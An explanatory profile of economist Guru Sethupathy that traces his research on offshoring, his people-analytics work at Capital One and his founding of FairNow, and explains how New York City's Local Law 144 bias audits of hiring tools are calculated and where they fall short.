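# Guru Sethupathy: from labor economics and McKinsey to founding FairNow

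## What did Guru Sethupathy do as an economist and at McKinsey?

Guru Sethupathy is an economist who has worked as an academic, a McKinsey consultant and the head of people analytics at the bank Capital One. He then founded FairNow, which sells software for AI governance and bias audits. AuditBoard, which makes software for corporate governance, risk and compliance, bought FairNow in October 2025 and renamed itself Optro in March 2026. Sethupathy is now Optro's general manager of AI governance.

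Four terms recur in Sethupathy's career. Human capital is the skills, knowledge and experience that make workers productive. People analytics is the use of data on employees and applicants to guide hiring, pay, promotion and retention. AI governance is the set of policies, records, tests and controls an organization uses to manage the AI systems it builds or buys. A bias audit tests whether a tool's results differ between groups, such as sexes or racial groups.

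| When | Stage |
|---|---|
| Early years, undated | Computer science degree at Stanford, then some years in technology and investment banking |
| Around 2009 | Economics research at Columbia, where Sethupathy took a PhD |
| Before McKinsey | Assistant professor of economics at Johns Hopkins |
| Until about 2015 | Engagement manager at McKinsey |
| From about 2015 | Chief economist at Opportunity@Work |
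| By July 2017 | Head of people analytics at Capital One |
| Until October 2025 | Founder and CEO of FairNow |
| 2026 | General manager of AI governance at Optro |

The best record of Sethupathy's career up to 2015 is *Guru Sethupathy*, a staff biography from New America, a Washington think tank. It lists a report due in the fall of 2015 as forthcoming, so most of the text must have been written before then. That makes it about a decade older than the recent conference biographies, and it dates from before Sethupathy had an AI company to promote.

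### Offshoring and wages

Sethupathy's main academic work is an article on offshoring, the practice of moving part of a firm's production abroad. It is about what happens to the workers a US firm keeps at home when offshoring becomes cheaper. The article was published in the *European Economic Review* in 2013, but a version under his fuller name, Prasanna Guru Sethupathy, dates from 2009.

Comparing firms that offshore with firms that don't will not show how offshoring affects pay and jobs. Firms that operate abroad tend to be larger and more productive to begin with, and such firms usually pay more. A firm might also move work abroad because it is already in trouble, in which case the trouble causes the layoffs that follow, not the move. To isolate the effect of offshoring, an economist needs a change that makes it cheaper for reasons unrelated to how any one firm is doing.

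Sethupathy (2013), in *Offshoring, wages, and employment*, used two events in Mexico to identify the effects of a fall in the marginal cost of offshoring there, meaning the cost of moving one more unit of work. Economists call this a natural experiment because events, rather than a researcher, caused some firms to be treated differently from others.

With firm-level data, Sethupathy then compared US firms likely to take advantage of the new opportunity with US firms unlikely to do so. The word "likely" matters. Had he sorted firms by whether they actually went to Mexico, the firms' own choices would have come back into the comparison, along with the problems that the natural experiment was meant to remove. In its simplest form, a comparison of this type comes down to one subtraction:

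*gap = (wage change at firms likely to offshore) − (wage change at firms unlikely to offshore)*

Anything that moves wages equally at all firms, such as a national boom, drops out.

Sethupathy found that domestic wages rose at firms likely to offshore and fell at firms unlikely to. He found no evidence that the first group cut more American jobs than the second. If firms offshored by replacing workers at home with cheaper ones abroad, as is popularly believed, the firms likely to offshore should have had falling wages and greater job losses.

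The explanation runs through productivity. When a firm moves some tasks to a cheaper place, the workers who did those tasks at home are exposed. But the firm's costs also fall, so it can cut prices, win customers and produce more, and it then needs more people for the tasks that stay. That second effect can offset the first. Sethupathy's theoretical model adds two ingredients. Firms differ from one another, so some gain from the new opportunity at the expense of their competitors. And labor markets are imperfect, which allows for rent-sharing: workers get a slice of their employer's profits on top of what they could earn elsewhere. A bare-bones version looks like this:

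*wage = outside wage + β × profit per hour of work*

where β is the workers' share. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the outside wage is $20 an hour, β is one fifth, and two rival firms each make $10 of profit per hour of work. Both pay $22. One of them starts sourcing from Mexico and its profit goes to $15, while the other loses customers and drops to $5. The first now pays $23 and the second $21, although the workers at both firms are exactly as skilled as before.

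The example also shows a problem with the method. A comparison group should ideally be unaffected by the event, but here the firms that stay home lose business to the firms that offshore. The subtraction gives a gap of $2, although the offshoring firm's workers gained only $1, so treating the whole gap as the benefit of offshoring would double the actual gain. Sethupathy avoids this error by reporting the rise and the fall separately, and the model includes the competitors' loss as an effect of offshoring.

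The job finding is only relative. If both groups of firms had cut 5 percent of their American staff, the test would have shown no difference between them, so "no greater job loss" does not mean that offshoring eliminated no jobs. The wage rise could also reflect a change in the mix of jobs, since a firm that sends its lowest-paid jobs to Mexico and hires engineers at home will show a higher average wage even if nobody on the payroll gets a raise. That cannot easily explain the falling wages at competitors, though, and rent-sharing can. Sethupathy describes the findings as "consistent with productivity effects," which is a weaker claim than having isolated those effects.

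Other trade economists have cited the paper, which has 65 citations on EconPapers. RePEc, a bibliographic database for economics, lists some of them on its author page, *Guru Sethupathy*. Arnaud Costinot and Jonathan Vogel cited the work in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2010, when it was still unpublished. David Hummels, Jakob Munch and Chong Xiang included it in their 2018 survey of offshoring and labor markets. In December 2016, after leaving academia, Sethupathy posted a public dataset for the article, *Data for: Offshoring, wages, and employment* (Sethupathy 2016).

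Sethupathy also wrote "Trade and Inequality in India" with trade economist Pravin Krishna. The paper appeared as a Columbia working paper in 2010 and a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper in 2011. In addition, he reviewed a book on offshoring by Robert Feenstra.

### Skills after a job loss

Sethupathy's second line of research was about which workers recover best after losing a job. Labor economists divide human capital into two types. General human capital is useful to many employers, such as clear writing, bookkeeping, or a common programming language. Specific human capital is worth most in one place, such as knowing the quirks of one manufacturer's equipment or whom to call in one company's purchasing department.

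According to New America's summary of the paper, Sethupathy found that after a job loss, workers with more general human capital get a new job sooner and at higher wages than workers with specific human capital. This makes intuitive sense. A layoff wipes out much of the value of specific skills because the employer who paid for them is gone, while general skills keep their value and fit more vacancies. Workers with general skills therefore get offers faster, and a worker who expects another offer soon can turn down a poor one.

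The finding is hard to assess because the paper is absent from RePEc's list and the one-sentence summary includes no title, data source or effect size. Workers with general skills probably differ from other workers in schooling, occupation and where they live, and any of those differences could speed up a job search. It is unclear whether Sethupathy accounted for them. The summary is good evidence of what interested him around this time, but readers can't learn much about the labor market from it.

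### Consulting on jobs and predicting hires

At McKinsey, Sethupathy was an engagement manager, the consultant who runs a client project day to day. He advised clients on human capital. According to New America, they included several higher education institutions that wanted better job outcomes for their students, and public and private employers that wanted advice on talent strategy, such as new ways to hire and train. The subject was close to that of his academic papers, but he was now advising the organizations that make the decisions.

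Sethupathy also led an internal team that built a machine-learning tool "to better predict hires for both McKinsey and its clients," according to New America. A machine-learning program works out a rule from past examples instead of following one that a person wrote. In hiring, the examples are past applications and their outcomes. The program finds the combinations of traits that went with a good outcome and scores new applicants by them.

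What the tool learns then depends on which outcome it is trained to predict, and "predict hires" leaves that open. If it learned from which applicants McKinsey had hired, it would mostly have learned to imitate McKinsey's recruiters, including their blind spots. Job performance is a more useful target, but an employer has performance records only for the people it hired. A model built on those records can therefore only offer guesses about rejected applicants, the group in which a better tool should find good candidates.

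McKinsey has not publicly described the tool's inputs or accuracy, or said whether the team compared its scores for men and women or for racial groups, so it would be wrong to call this early work on bias. But Sethupathy was helping to build hiring algorithms by 2015, eight years before New York City began enforcing a law on bias audits for this general type of software.

### *Digital America* and Opportunity@Work

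New America also credits Sethupathy with leading a report called "Digitization in the US economy" for the McKinsey Global Institute, McKinsey's in-house economic research arm. The report was due in the fall of 2015 and is almost certainly *Digital America*, which the institute published on the same subject that December. The word "led" comes from a staff biography written before publication, and in a consulting firm it usually means running the working team under more senior partners.

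The main finding of the McKinsey Global Institute report, subtitled "a tale of the haves and have-mores," was that the US economy was realizing only 18 percent of its digital potential. The institute was now worried about the widening gap between the most advanced users of technology and everyone else, rather than the gap between people with and without computers. It found that the leading companies were ahead in market share and profit growth, and that workers with the most sophisticated digital skills earned far more than the national average.

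A percentage like that measures the economy against a frontier set by the leaders. If the leaders advance quickly enough, the score can fall even in a year when every company in the country buys more software.

The pattern resembles the one in the offshoring paper. In both, a new opportunity (Mexican production in one, digital technology in the other) mainly benefits the firms equipped to use it, and they gain ground on their competitors. Pay rises too, but for different reasons. In the offshoring model, workers share in their employer's profits, while the digital report attributes the higher pay to scarce skills.

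Around 2015 Sethupathy moved to Opportunity@Work, an organization housed at New America that tries to open up jobs to people who have the skills but lack the usual credentials. He was its chief economist and also directed its product development. He had left by July 2017, when *Analytics, AI and the Future of Work* (2017), an episode of The Gartner Talent Angle, a podcast for human resources executives, introduced him as head of people analytics at a Fortune 100 company.

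### How the biographies changed

The podcast's introduction reused New America's description of Sethupathy's academic years almost word for word. He had studied "how globalization and technology are changing labor markets," specifically productivity, employment, skills, wages and inequality. The introduction didn't describe this as AI research, although the episode had AI in its title.

By 2025, descriptions of his career had changed. According to HR Technology Conference's *Guru Sethupathy*, a speaker page for a September session, Sethupathy began in academia, researching AI and its implications for jobs, and at McKinsey advised Fortune 100 leaders on using AI while managing its risks. Transform's *Guru Sethupathy*, another 2025 speaker page, adds that he has written research papers on bias in algorithmic systems and on AI's implications for jobs. Both pages mention nearly two decades of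 work, which, counting back from 2025, includes the years of the offshoring paper.

The claim about academic research on AI is the hardest to square with the record. Everything on RePEc's list concerns trade, offshoring or inequality, and the database's own classification of Sethupathy's work has two fields, development and international trade. The job-loss paper is about skills. "Technology" was part of the stated research agenda, and someone writing a speaker page in 2025 could easily have turned that into "AI." But it is a stretch. (The career did not start in academia either: the jobs in technology and banking came first.)

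Searches turned up no title, journal or date for the papers on algorithmic bias, but the papers may still exist. RePEc covers economics, so it would never list a company white paper or an article for human resources managers. Its profile of Sethupathy is also out of date, since it still places Sethupathy at Columbia. If the papers exist, they more likely come from the later years in industry than from Columbia or Johns Hopkins.

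The McKinsey claim is better supported, at least in part. The hiring tool used machine learning, so Sethupathy did work with AI there, and consultants rarely publish what they tell clients. Transform's wording, "analytics and AI," is also more cautious than the HR Technology Conference's plain "AI." The part about risk has no support from the time. New America's account covers student outcomes, talent strategy, the hiring tool and digitization, but does not mention the risks of AI. McKinsey was certainly studying automation then. The December 2015 announcement that carried *Digital America* also advertised an analysis of how much working time existing technology could automate in more than 750 occupations, but nothing connects Sethupathy to that analysis.

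## How did work at Capital One lead to a concern with AI in hiring?

In March 2017 Sethupathy became head of people analytics at Capital One. He had studied employers as an economist and advised them as a consultant, and the new job gave him one employer's personnel records and a staff to work on them. The team grew from about 25 people when he arrived to 75 by early 2019 and about 100 by the end of 2020.

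Those numbers, like most of what outsiders know about the team, come from Sethupathy. David Green, a consultant who writes about people analytics, interviewed him twice while he ran the team. The first interview, *How can you scale People Analytics in a Global Organisation?*, is from 2019 and is on myHRfuture, a training site for human resources (HR) staff. The second, *How Capital One Delivers Value at Scale with People Analytics*, is a podcast recorded just before Christmas 2020 and gives a longer account.

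*Excellence in People Analytics* (Ferrar and Green, 2021) includes Capital One among its 31 case studies. The book isn't independent confirmation, because this is the same Green and Sethupathy is the only person listed for the Capital One case.

### One team for data and advice

In many companies, one department stores the data on employees, another writes reports and a third advises managers. On The Gartner Talent Angle in July 2017, Sethupathy discussed how to overcome such silos. Capital One may have had them too, since Qwoted's *12th Annual Human Capital Analytics Conference 2017* (2017) lists Sethupathy as the bank's head of people analytics and someone else as its head of HR analytics, though one may have worked for the other.

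Sethupathy put the whole chain of work on HR data under one leader, an arrangement he called vertical integration. Once someone had entered a record in the HR system, his team took over. Its data group worked with the bank's engineers to move the record to the cloud, then organized it and controlled its use. A products group used the data to build tools, including automatic alerts to managers when more people than usual were leaving. Other groups analyzed the same data and advised the business, and an innovation group worked on projects that might take years to produce results.

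The change mainly made it easier to set priorities. Before, an analyst who needed promotion records, for example, had to bargain with the people who decided which data to move first. Once one person led both teams, the data engineers could work next on the data the analysts needed most urgently.

By 2019 each of the bank's five lines of business had its own analytics team, which also covered a companywide subject such as pay or diversity. A separate team worked on recruiting. Sethupathy hired few people with a background in HR. He looked for economists, data scientists, psychologists and consultants who were good at solving problems.

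The team's growth from 25 to 100 probably overstates the hiring. Sethupathy told myHRfuture that he brought data management into the team, so some of the new members may have just changed departments. He did not say how many.

### Workflow

One of the team's products, Workflow, shows an employee's history at the bank in one place. A manager can see the person's past roles, levels, pay changes, managers, ratings and feedback. Sethupathy said this was harder to build than it sounds, because the team had to connect all those records over time.

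He wanted it for meetings in which managers discuss who is doing well. One manager remembers that an employee struggled three years ago, another thinks it was two or four years ago, and a third says the last two years have been excellent. Sethupathy called the stories that grow out of such talk "mythologies." With Workflow open, someone can settle the disagreement by looking up the ratings. The same kind of tool works for whole teams. If a manager blames poor results on the weak performers they inherited, colleagues can check how those people were rated at the time.

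This corrects a false memory only if the record is right. If a manager gave someone an unfairly low rating in 2018, Workflow would reproduce it, and the people in the meeting would probably trust it more than a colleague's recollection. Sethupathy remarked that mythologies and biases can blur into each other. Checking the record is enough to correct a mythology, but finding a biased rating requires asking how the manager arrived at it.

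### Letting anyone apply

By the end of 2020, hiring was among the team's top priorities. Sethupathy thought the way companies hire was "fundamentally broken." The bank was changing its interviews and case exercises, and his team was working on software for the first round of screening. He imagined letting anyone in the world apply and using a tool to narrow the field, instead of recruiting business and engineering majors from "10, 15 Universities." Opportunity@Work had pursued a similar goal.

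A list of universities is already a crude screening tool, which employers use because recruiters have limited time. In an invented example, 100,000 people want to apply to a company whose recruiters can read 5,000 applications. The recruiters have to ignore 95 percent of the applicants, and a list of schools is a quick way to choose which ones. Software can score all 100,000 at little extra cost, so a strong candidate from an unlisted college is at least considered.

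But the same reach makes a flaw in the software worse than a flaw in a recruiter. If 50 recruiters share the applications at random and five of them mark people down for having taken time off to raise children, about a tenth of those parents are judged unfairly. If a single tool with the same bias reads every application, all of those parents are judged unfairly, and they will get the same result if they apply again next year. In *The AI Guru Talks Regulations*, a later interview on the recruiting show The Chad and Cheese Podcast, Sethupathy agreed with the host that AI takes its bias from people and then affects far more applicants at once. He added that a well-made system could spread good results just as widely.

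Amazon dropped an AI recruiting tool after finding that it was biased against women, an episode that HR Brew's *Silly inefficient humans discuss AI at HR Transform* (2022) dates to 2018. A tool can pick up a bias that nobody intended by imitating past recruiters. The McKinsey tool may also have run this risk.

When an employer that has hired from 15 universities for years opens up applications, its performance records are least informative about the new applicants the screening tool is supposed to let in. Old ratings can also mislead the tool. If the employer trains the model to find people who will earn high ratings, the model learns from the unfair rating from 2018, and a mistake about one employee can affect applicants who have never worked there. Sethupathy did not tell Green what data the screening tool would learn from, so it is unclear whether Capital One's version had either problem.

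Sethupathy said he wanted to make hiring, promotion and pay as fair as possible, which he called one of his passions. To him, fairness meant meritocracy, with the best people succeeding and everyone getting help to do their best. He did not say how he would judge whether the bank was getting closer to it. The biography in myHRfuture's 2023 interview *How to Ensure AI in HR is Fair, Effective and Explainable* credits his team with technologies that changed how Capital One hires, but it has no figures on who applied or who was hired.

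### Trying to change managers' behavior

Better information does not help much if managers carry on as before, so in 2019 the team ran trials of nudges. These are short, well-timed prompts meant to change people's behavior without giving them orders. Some were meant to help employees find a career path. Sethupathy also talked about making people better managers.

His verdict at the end of 2020 was that "there seems to be something there," and he was open about the weaknesses. Some of the trials were small, so a few unusual participants could have swung the result. People had also chosen whether to take part. Managers who sign up for help with managing may be the ones who were already trying to improve, and some of them would have improved without any nudges:

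*observed gap = effect of the nudge + gap that would have appeared anyway*

Say the volunteers' scores on a staff survey rise by 5 points and everyone else's by 1. The observed gap is 4. If the volunteers would have gained 3 points without the nudges, 2 of those 4 points come from who signed up, and the nudges are worth only the other 2. (These numbers are invented too.)

Sethupathy argued that the trials were more convincing when taken together. Combining trials helps with small samples, since chance errors tend to cancel out, but it doesn't correct for self-selection. If keen managers volunteer for every trial, every trial errs in the same direction, and the average is stable but still wrong. Assigning the nudges at random among the volunteers would fix the comparison, although the result might still not hold for managers who never volunteer.

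He didn't know how to make the changes last either. A manager might improve for three months and then slip back. It was also unclear what a good nudge looks like. A personal message is more relevant than a general one, but the recipient may take it as criticism. Prompts need to come more often than quarterly, but not daily, which is a nuisance. The plan for 2021 was to build a platform on which the team could test such choices continually.

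Sethupathy was in no hurry. He told Green that if he were an HR chief and saw someone move too fast and fail, he would probably want to shut the work down.

### Early cautions about AI

In 2019, Sethupathy told myHRfuture that a people analytics team could deliver a lot of value without machine learning. He said teams that used it should put guardrails around it, because machine learning that goes wrong "can quickly destroy value," but he did not say what the guardrails should be. He also advised teams to think about the privacy and ethics of employee data, and said it was better not to measure something than to measure it badly.

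Recruiting Headlines' *The Data Driven Conference (recap)*, a blogger's report from an event in New York, confirms part of this attitude. According to the report, Sethupathy told the audience that not everything can be measured. The event was probably the one in Hunt Scanlon's *April 2018 Conference Attendee List* (2018).

The clearest warning about bias from Sethupathy's Capital One years is in the program for a Human Capital Institute conference session, *Using AI Responsibly in HR*, where he was to "throw some cold water" on the hype. According to the program, AI in unskilled hands could lead to bias, legal and reputational risk, and even "the destruction of value." The session is undated but probably took place between 2018 and 2022, because the program lists Sethupathy as head of People Strategy & Analytics, while conference listings from 2017 and 2018 use only "people analytics." The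 phrase about destroying value hints at a date near the 2019 interview, but this is weak evidence because he could have used the same phrase years apart.

The worry was already common in his profession. Human Resource Executive (2018), a trade magazine, had put discrimination by hiring software on its November cover.

At the end of 2020, Green asked Sethupathy for his biggest concern about people analytics, and he named two. He feared that the field would chase clever projects without practical effect and fade away as a fad, and he was having second thoughts about giving everyone data. Neither concern was about biased algorithms.

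He had come to Capital One wanting to build products that anybody could use, whatever their skill with numbers. He learned that people often draw the wrong conclusions from data. If a team of ten loses one person in one quarter and two in the next, its departure rate has doubled, and an inexperienced manager may see a crisis when the change could easily be chance. Sethupathy suggested building reminders about small samples and self-selection into the products. Wide access to the data also put employees' privacy at risk, and new privacy laws in California and the European Union had made that risk more serious.

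According to SHRM's *How We Empowered Executives to Leverage HR Data* (2022), a conference session by Sethupathy and a colleague, Capital One responded by giving every employee access to a people analytics product in 2021, with permissions that determined which data each person could see. By June 2022, half of the bank's executives were active users. The session description does not define "active," and use is weak evidence that the executives read the numbers correctly.

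In his interviews as head of the team, Sethupathy mostly treated unfairness as a human problem that data could help to solve. His doubts about data and machine learning largely concerned error and waste. The HCI session connected the two subjects, and by 2023 bias was his central concern. He told myHRfuture that year that AI could improve on human biases, but that careless use could also "scale biases in frightening ways." Unlike when he gave his earlier warnings, he by then had a commercial reason to stress the danger, since FairNow shared the interview among its press releases in April 2023.

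### A flight simulator for office work

Sethupathy stepped down as head after four and a half years, according to a biography SHRM published in June 2022, which would mean he did so around September 2021. The 2023 myHRfuture interview says he held the job until 2022. Sources also differ on his rank. He was a vice president in 2018 and 2019 and a managing vice president by March 2021, but HR Technology Conference's 2025 speaker page lists him as a senior vice president.

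He stayed at the bank as entrepreneur in residence, a post for someone who develops new ventures inside a company. He worked on technology for hiring and developing staff, and advised the president of Capital One's credit card business on talent and the future of work.

One project was a learning simulator, which Sethupathy compared to a flight simulator for knowledge workers. Employees practiced skills in simulated situations while AI gave them feedback. He believed people learn far more by doing than by taking a course, and he hoped faster training would also ease the bank's shortages of some skills. He did not say which jobs the simulator was for, or whether people who used it became better at them.

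The simulator carried lower stakes than screening because an employee who gets poor feedback can try again or ask a colleague, while an applicant rejected by a tool usually never learns why. Sethupathy left Capital One after about six years to start FairNow, but was still consulting on the simulator in 2023.

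## Why did Sethupathy found FairNow, and how does a hiring bias audit work?

US banks have faced laws against lending discrimination for decades, so they tightly control the models that help decide who gets a loan. Sethupathy learned about this work at Capital One. He expected other fields to need similar controls, including hiring, where he thought few employers knew how to do this work. He gave this account of FairNow's origins on The Chad and Cheese Podcast, probably in late summer 2023.

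FairNow launched its software on March 30 of that year. In April, Sethupathy told myHRfuture that he started the company because most companies already used automation or AI somewhere in HR, many could not tell whether it was biased, and regulation was coming.

He put the share of companies using such tools at 50 to 70 percent. At one point in the interview he said a majority of HR leaders didn't know whether their tools were biased, but at another he said "nearly half" of chief executives and HR chiefs didn't know. His launch announcement, *FairNow Emerges with Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Analytics Management Platform* (2023), adds that vendors supply over 90 percent of the AI in HR. Sethupathy named no study for any of these numbers, so they can't be traced. He also counted any tool with predictive modeling as AI, which includes statistical methods much older than ChatGPT. The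 figures are best read as a founder's case for his product.

Sethupathy's account of asking dozens of HR executives how many models their departments used is more persuasive. He also asked people who worked for them, and he says not one executive had the right number. These were conversations with potential customers, but an employer has to know which tools it uses before it can test them for bias.

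Sources call Sethupathy both "founder" and "co-founder." The launch announcement describes FairNow as "founded by Guru Sethupathy," while myHRfuture called him co-founder two weeks later. FairNow's team page also lists him as co-founder. It lists Steve Denton as chief technology officer and Lisa Goldman as chief operating officer, but gives neither a founder's title. Sethupathy said some of his colleagues had also come from Capital One, but no source names a second founder.

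### Fair, explainable and effective

FairNow judged HR tools by whether they were fair, explainable and effective. Sethupathy didn't define these terms exactly in the interview, but their meaning is fairly clear. A fair tool isn't biased against any group, an explainable one produces results that someone can give reasons for, and an effective one does its job, such as finding better employees.

A tool can have some of these qualities without the others. For example, a program that tosses a coin for each applicant passes every group at about the same rate and is easy to explain, but it is useless for hiring. Sethupathy also warned that a tool's performance can "drift" and get worse over time, and that results depend on how people use it. He therefore wanted employers to keep measuring the tool and its users together.

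On the podcast, Sethupathy cited a randomized trial to support his view that AI can reduce human bias. He said researchers told some candidates that people would assess them and others that AI would, and more women chose to continue when the assessor was AI. The trial is evidence that women expected AI to treat them more fairly, but it doesn't show that AI did so. Sethupathy added that an employer would still have to make sure its system was less biased.

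### What Local Law 144 requires

New York City passed Local Law 144 in 2021 and began enforcing it on July 5, 2023. The law covers automated employment decision tools, meaning software whose score, classification or recommendation substantially assists or replaces human judgment in hiring or promotion. An employer may use one only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and give applicants who live in the city 10 business days' notice before using the tool.

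The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) defines "substantially" narrowly. A tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. If an employer gives a tool's score 30 percent of the weight and an interview 70 percent, the tool needs no audit, even if its score decides many close cases.

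The law covers early screening, where many applicants drop out, but not software that searches for people who haven't applied yet. The employer is responsible for having the tool audited, even if it bought the tool from a vendor.

### Calculating the impact ratio

If a tool sorts applicants into those who advance and those who don't, the auditor first works out each group's selection rate, the share of its members who advance. The impact ratio then compares each group with the most successful one:

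*impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ highest group's selection rate*

Suppose 200 men and 150 women apply for a job.

| Group | Applied | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 200 | 80 | 40% | 1.00 |
| Women | 150 | 45 | 30% | 0.75 |

The women's ratio is 0.75 because 30 divided by 40 is 0.75. In other words, women advanced at three quarters of the men's rate.

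The auditor repeats the calculation for racial and ethnic groups and for combinations such as Black women, because a gap can be larger in a combination than in either category alone. In one of the city's invented examples, women have a ratio of 0.98 and no racial group falls below 0.84, but Native American women have a ratio of 0.79. That group has only 17 applicants, so if the tool had selected eight of them instead of seven, the ratio would have been 0.90. Auditors may leave out groups that make up less than 2 percent of the data, which prevents some false alarms, but the audit may then not assess the smallest groups.

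Section 5-301 of *The Rules of the City of New York* lists the required calculations but sets no minimum passing ratio, and one of its examples includes a ratio of 0.33. The city department confirms in its guidance for employers, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), that the law requires no specific action after a poor result.

Many people nevertheless look for a ratio of at least 0.80 because of a federal guideline, the four-fifths rule. FairNow's *What Is the NYC AI Hiring Law?* treats a lower ratio as a possible sign of bias, not as a breach of Local Law 144. An employer with a low ratio can still face legal action under federal, state and city anti-discrimination laws.

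The 0.80 threshold is a rough guide at best. With three more women selected, the example above would reach it exactly. Even if the tool treated men and women alike, chance alone would produce a gap as wide as the one in the table about one time in 20. The impact ratio does not account for chance, and the city has set no standard for statistical significance.

### Tools that give scores

Some tools score applicants without deciding who advances. For these, the auditor finds the median score of the whole sample and calculates the share of each group that scored above it. A group's impact ratio is its share divided by the highest group's share. In the city's example of a tool that scores "culture fit," 54.3 percent of men and 44.7 percent of women scored above the median, so the women's ratio is 0.82.

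This test can miss serious bias because few employers hire half of the people who apply. If 100 men and 100 women take an assessment and 50 of each score above the median, the impact ratio is 1.00. But if the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 18 of them are men, then 18 percent of the men and 2 percent of the women get an interview, a ratio of 0.11.

Conversely, if an employer rejects only the lowest-scoring tenth of applicants, a gap around the median may make no difference to anyone. A better test would use the employer's own cutoff. The city's calculations are only a minimum, so auditors can add this test, but they don't have to.

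The audits also measure only one type of bias, and only for race and gender, according to *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded to the law. They don't cover age, so a tool that rejects nearly everyone over 50 could still have perfect ratios.

### What FairNow's software did

FairNow's launch announcement describes software that connected to an employer's HR systems, including the ones that store job applications. It tracked new regulations and automated preparation for audits. It also monitored algorithms and hiring processes, and showed the results on a dashboard so the client could fix problems. The company sold to employers and to vendors who wanted to reassure their customers.

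*AI Governance for HR with Guru Sethupathy*, a profile by the FairNow reseller Lever Talent, describes the steps in more detail. A new client first named a risk officer, an executive accountable for the risks, and an owner for each model, usually the data scientist who built it. The client then adopted policies on matters such as fairness and privacy. Each model got a risk rating based on its effect on people, how often the client used it and which laws applied. A low-risk model needed little more than an owner and an entry in the inventory. Hiring tools were high-risk and went through automated bias audits, which clients could repeat on a schedule.

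Lever Talent said automation would save money because a traditional audit often cost more than $50,000 per tool. As a reseller, it had an interest in making traditional audits look expensive.

When the podcast hosts asked Sethupathy where a company should go for an audit, he said, "They can come to us." FairNow was offering audits within months of its launch announcement, which had mentioned only preparing for them. The clearest proof that it carried them out is its *Bias Audit for Ashby's Criteria Evaluation Model* (2024), in which FairNow calls itself an independent auditor under Local Law 144.

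### The Ashby audit

Ashby makes recruiting software. Its tool reads a résumé and decides whether the applicant meets each criterion a recruiter has set for the job. FairNow examined 123,610 of these decisions from January to August 2024, using the sex and race that applicants reported in a survey.

The tool had been available only since July, so to get enough data, Ashby's recruiting team wrote criteria for earlier job postings and ran the tool on the old applications. FairNow disclosed that the audit combined these results with data from the tool's actual use. The applicants were real, but the tool had played no part in the original decisions. The city defines historical data as data from the tool's use in assessing candidates, so the added results arguably count as test data.

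Women had an impact ratio of 94.1 percent. Asian applicants had the lowest ratio among the racial groups FairNow assessed, at 90.0 percent. The lowest ratio overall was 86.4 percent, for Asian women compared with white men. Every ratio was above 80 percent, so FairNow reported no evidence of disparate impact (a large gap in results between groups). The client received a report with these tables and descriptions of the tool and the data. FairNow did not assess whether Local Law 144 applied to Ashby's tool.

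The results are reassuring only about single decisions. An applicant for a job with five criteria appears in the data five times, and small gaps on each criterion can add up. In the audit, men met 69.8 percent of criteria and women 65.7 percent. If a recruiter interviewed only people who met all five, and meeting one criterion were unrelated to meeting the others, about 17 percent of men and 12 percent of women would get an interview. The ratio of the women's rate to the men's would be 0.74. That is close to a worst case, because people who meet one criterion are probably more likely to meet the next, which shrinks the gap. Ashby doesn't combine the criteria into an overall score, but recruiters might, and the audit did not test for that.

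FairNow also left out the 11.4 percent of cases in which the tool was uncertain. This could hide a gap if the tool were uncertain about one group more often and recruiters passed those people over. Because of missing survey answers, FairNow lacked the applicant's sex, race or both for nearly 20 percent of the decisions, and the city forbids auditors to guess them. If people who skip such questions fare differently from those who answer, the published ratios are off by an unknown amount.

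To ensure independence, the city bars auditors who helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, work for the employer or vendor, or have a significant financial interest in either. It does not approve auditors or keep a list of them. In September 2024, a month after the audit, a FairNow press release listed Ashby among the vendors that had recently joined its platform. The rules don't clearly forbid a company from auditing a customer of its own software, but the arrangement gives the auditor a reason to keep the client happy.

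Asked on the podcast why anyone should trust FairNow, Sethupathy said that bad audits would hurt the company, so it had to be careful. That is a real incentive, but only if somebody finds the mistakes. He also said he had been doing this "for decades," but accounts of his earlier jobs include no algorithm audits.

### Synthetic résumés

Some employers have too little data for a normal audit because their tool is new or few applicants state their race and sex. FairNow developed a set of artificial résumés for these employers. The company published a white paper on the method, *Synthetic Fairness Simulation*, and the OECD's catalogue of AI tools explains it in an entry titled *FairNow*.

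FairNow starts with résumé templates for a wide range of jobs and levels. It adds details that suggest a particular race and sex but keeps all job-related qualifications the same. The tool under test then scores the résumés. For example, two accountants might have the same degree and experience, but only one belongs to a women's professional network. If the tool gives the member's résumé 76 points and the other 82, the membership must have caused the difference, because nothing else differs.

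This isolates the effect of sex better than real applications can, since real men and women also differ in many other ways. It can also cover groups that the city's audits omit, and FairNow used it to test a recruiting company's AI for bias by disability and gender identity.

But a test that keeps qualifications identical misses one of the main ways a hiring tool can disadvantage a group. Suppose a tool marks people down for a career break, and more women than men have taken one. In matched résumés, the man and the woman have the same work history, so their scores are equal, but real applications would reveal the gap. A related weakness, acknowledged in the OECD entry, is that synthetic data may lack the variety of real applications and lag behind changes in who applies.

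Synthetic data is therefore a poor substitute when real data is available, so the city lets an employer rely on test data only if there is too little historical data for a statistically significant audit. The published summary must explain why the employer used test data. Lever Talent also promoted FairNow's simulations to companies "hesitant to share their data," but the city's rules don't list reluctance as a valid reason.

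The podcast hosts also pointed out that a vendor's tool might pass an audit and then become biased after a customer adapted it with its own data. Sethupathy agreed, saying that one algorithm trained on five sets of data is really five models, and that four could be good while the fifth was biased. A vendor's clean result on FairNow's résumés would therefore apply only to the version FairNow tested. His solution was to audit the vendor's customers as well and give each one a score.

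### Sethupathy on regulation

Sethupathy said on the podcast that he didn't love the New York law and would have written it differently, but he credited it with making companies pay attention. He didn't list his objections. Stephen Jordan, FairNow's lead data scientist, had raised four objections in an April 2023 post on the company's blog, *Understanding NYC's Local Law 144 to Regulate AI in Hiring*.

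Jordan thought the law covered too few tools. In his reading, it left out generative AI and tools that influenced a decision without being the main factor. He also opposed making employers publish their results, since people could take the ratios out of context and scare companies away from good tools. He saw no reason to let applicants opt out of a tool that had proved unbiased.

The last objection overstates the law. The city's rules require employers to tell applicants how to ask for an alternative process if there is one, but not to offer one. The objection to publishing has some merit because a ratio can change a lot in a small group, but applicants and researchers need the published figures to judge an audit for themselves. All four changes would also have benefited FairNow. Two would have widened coverage, creating more tools to audit, and the other two would have made things easier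 for its customers.

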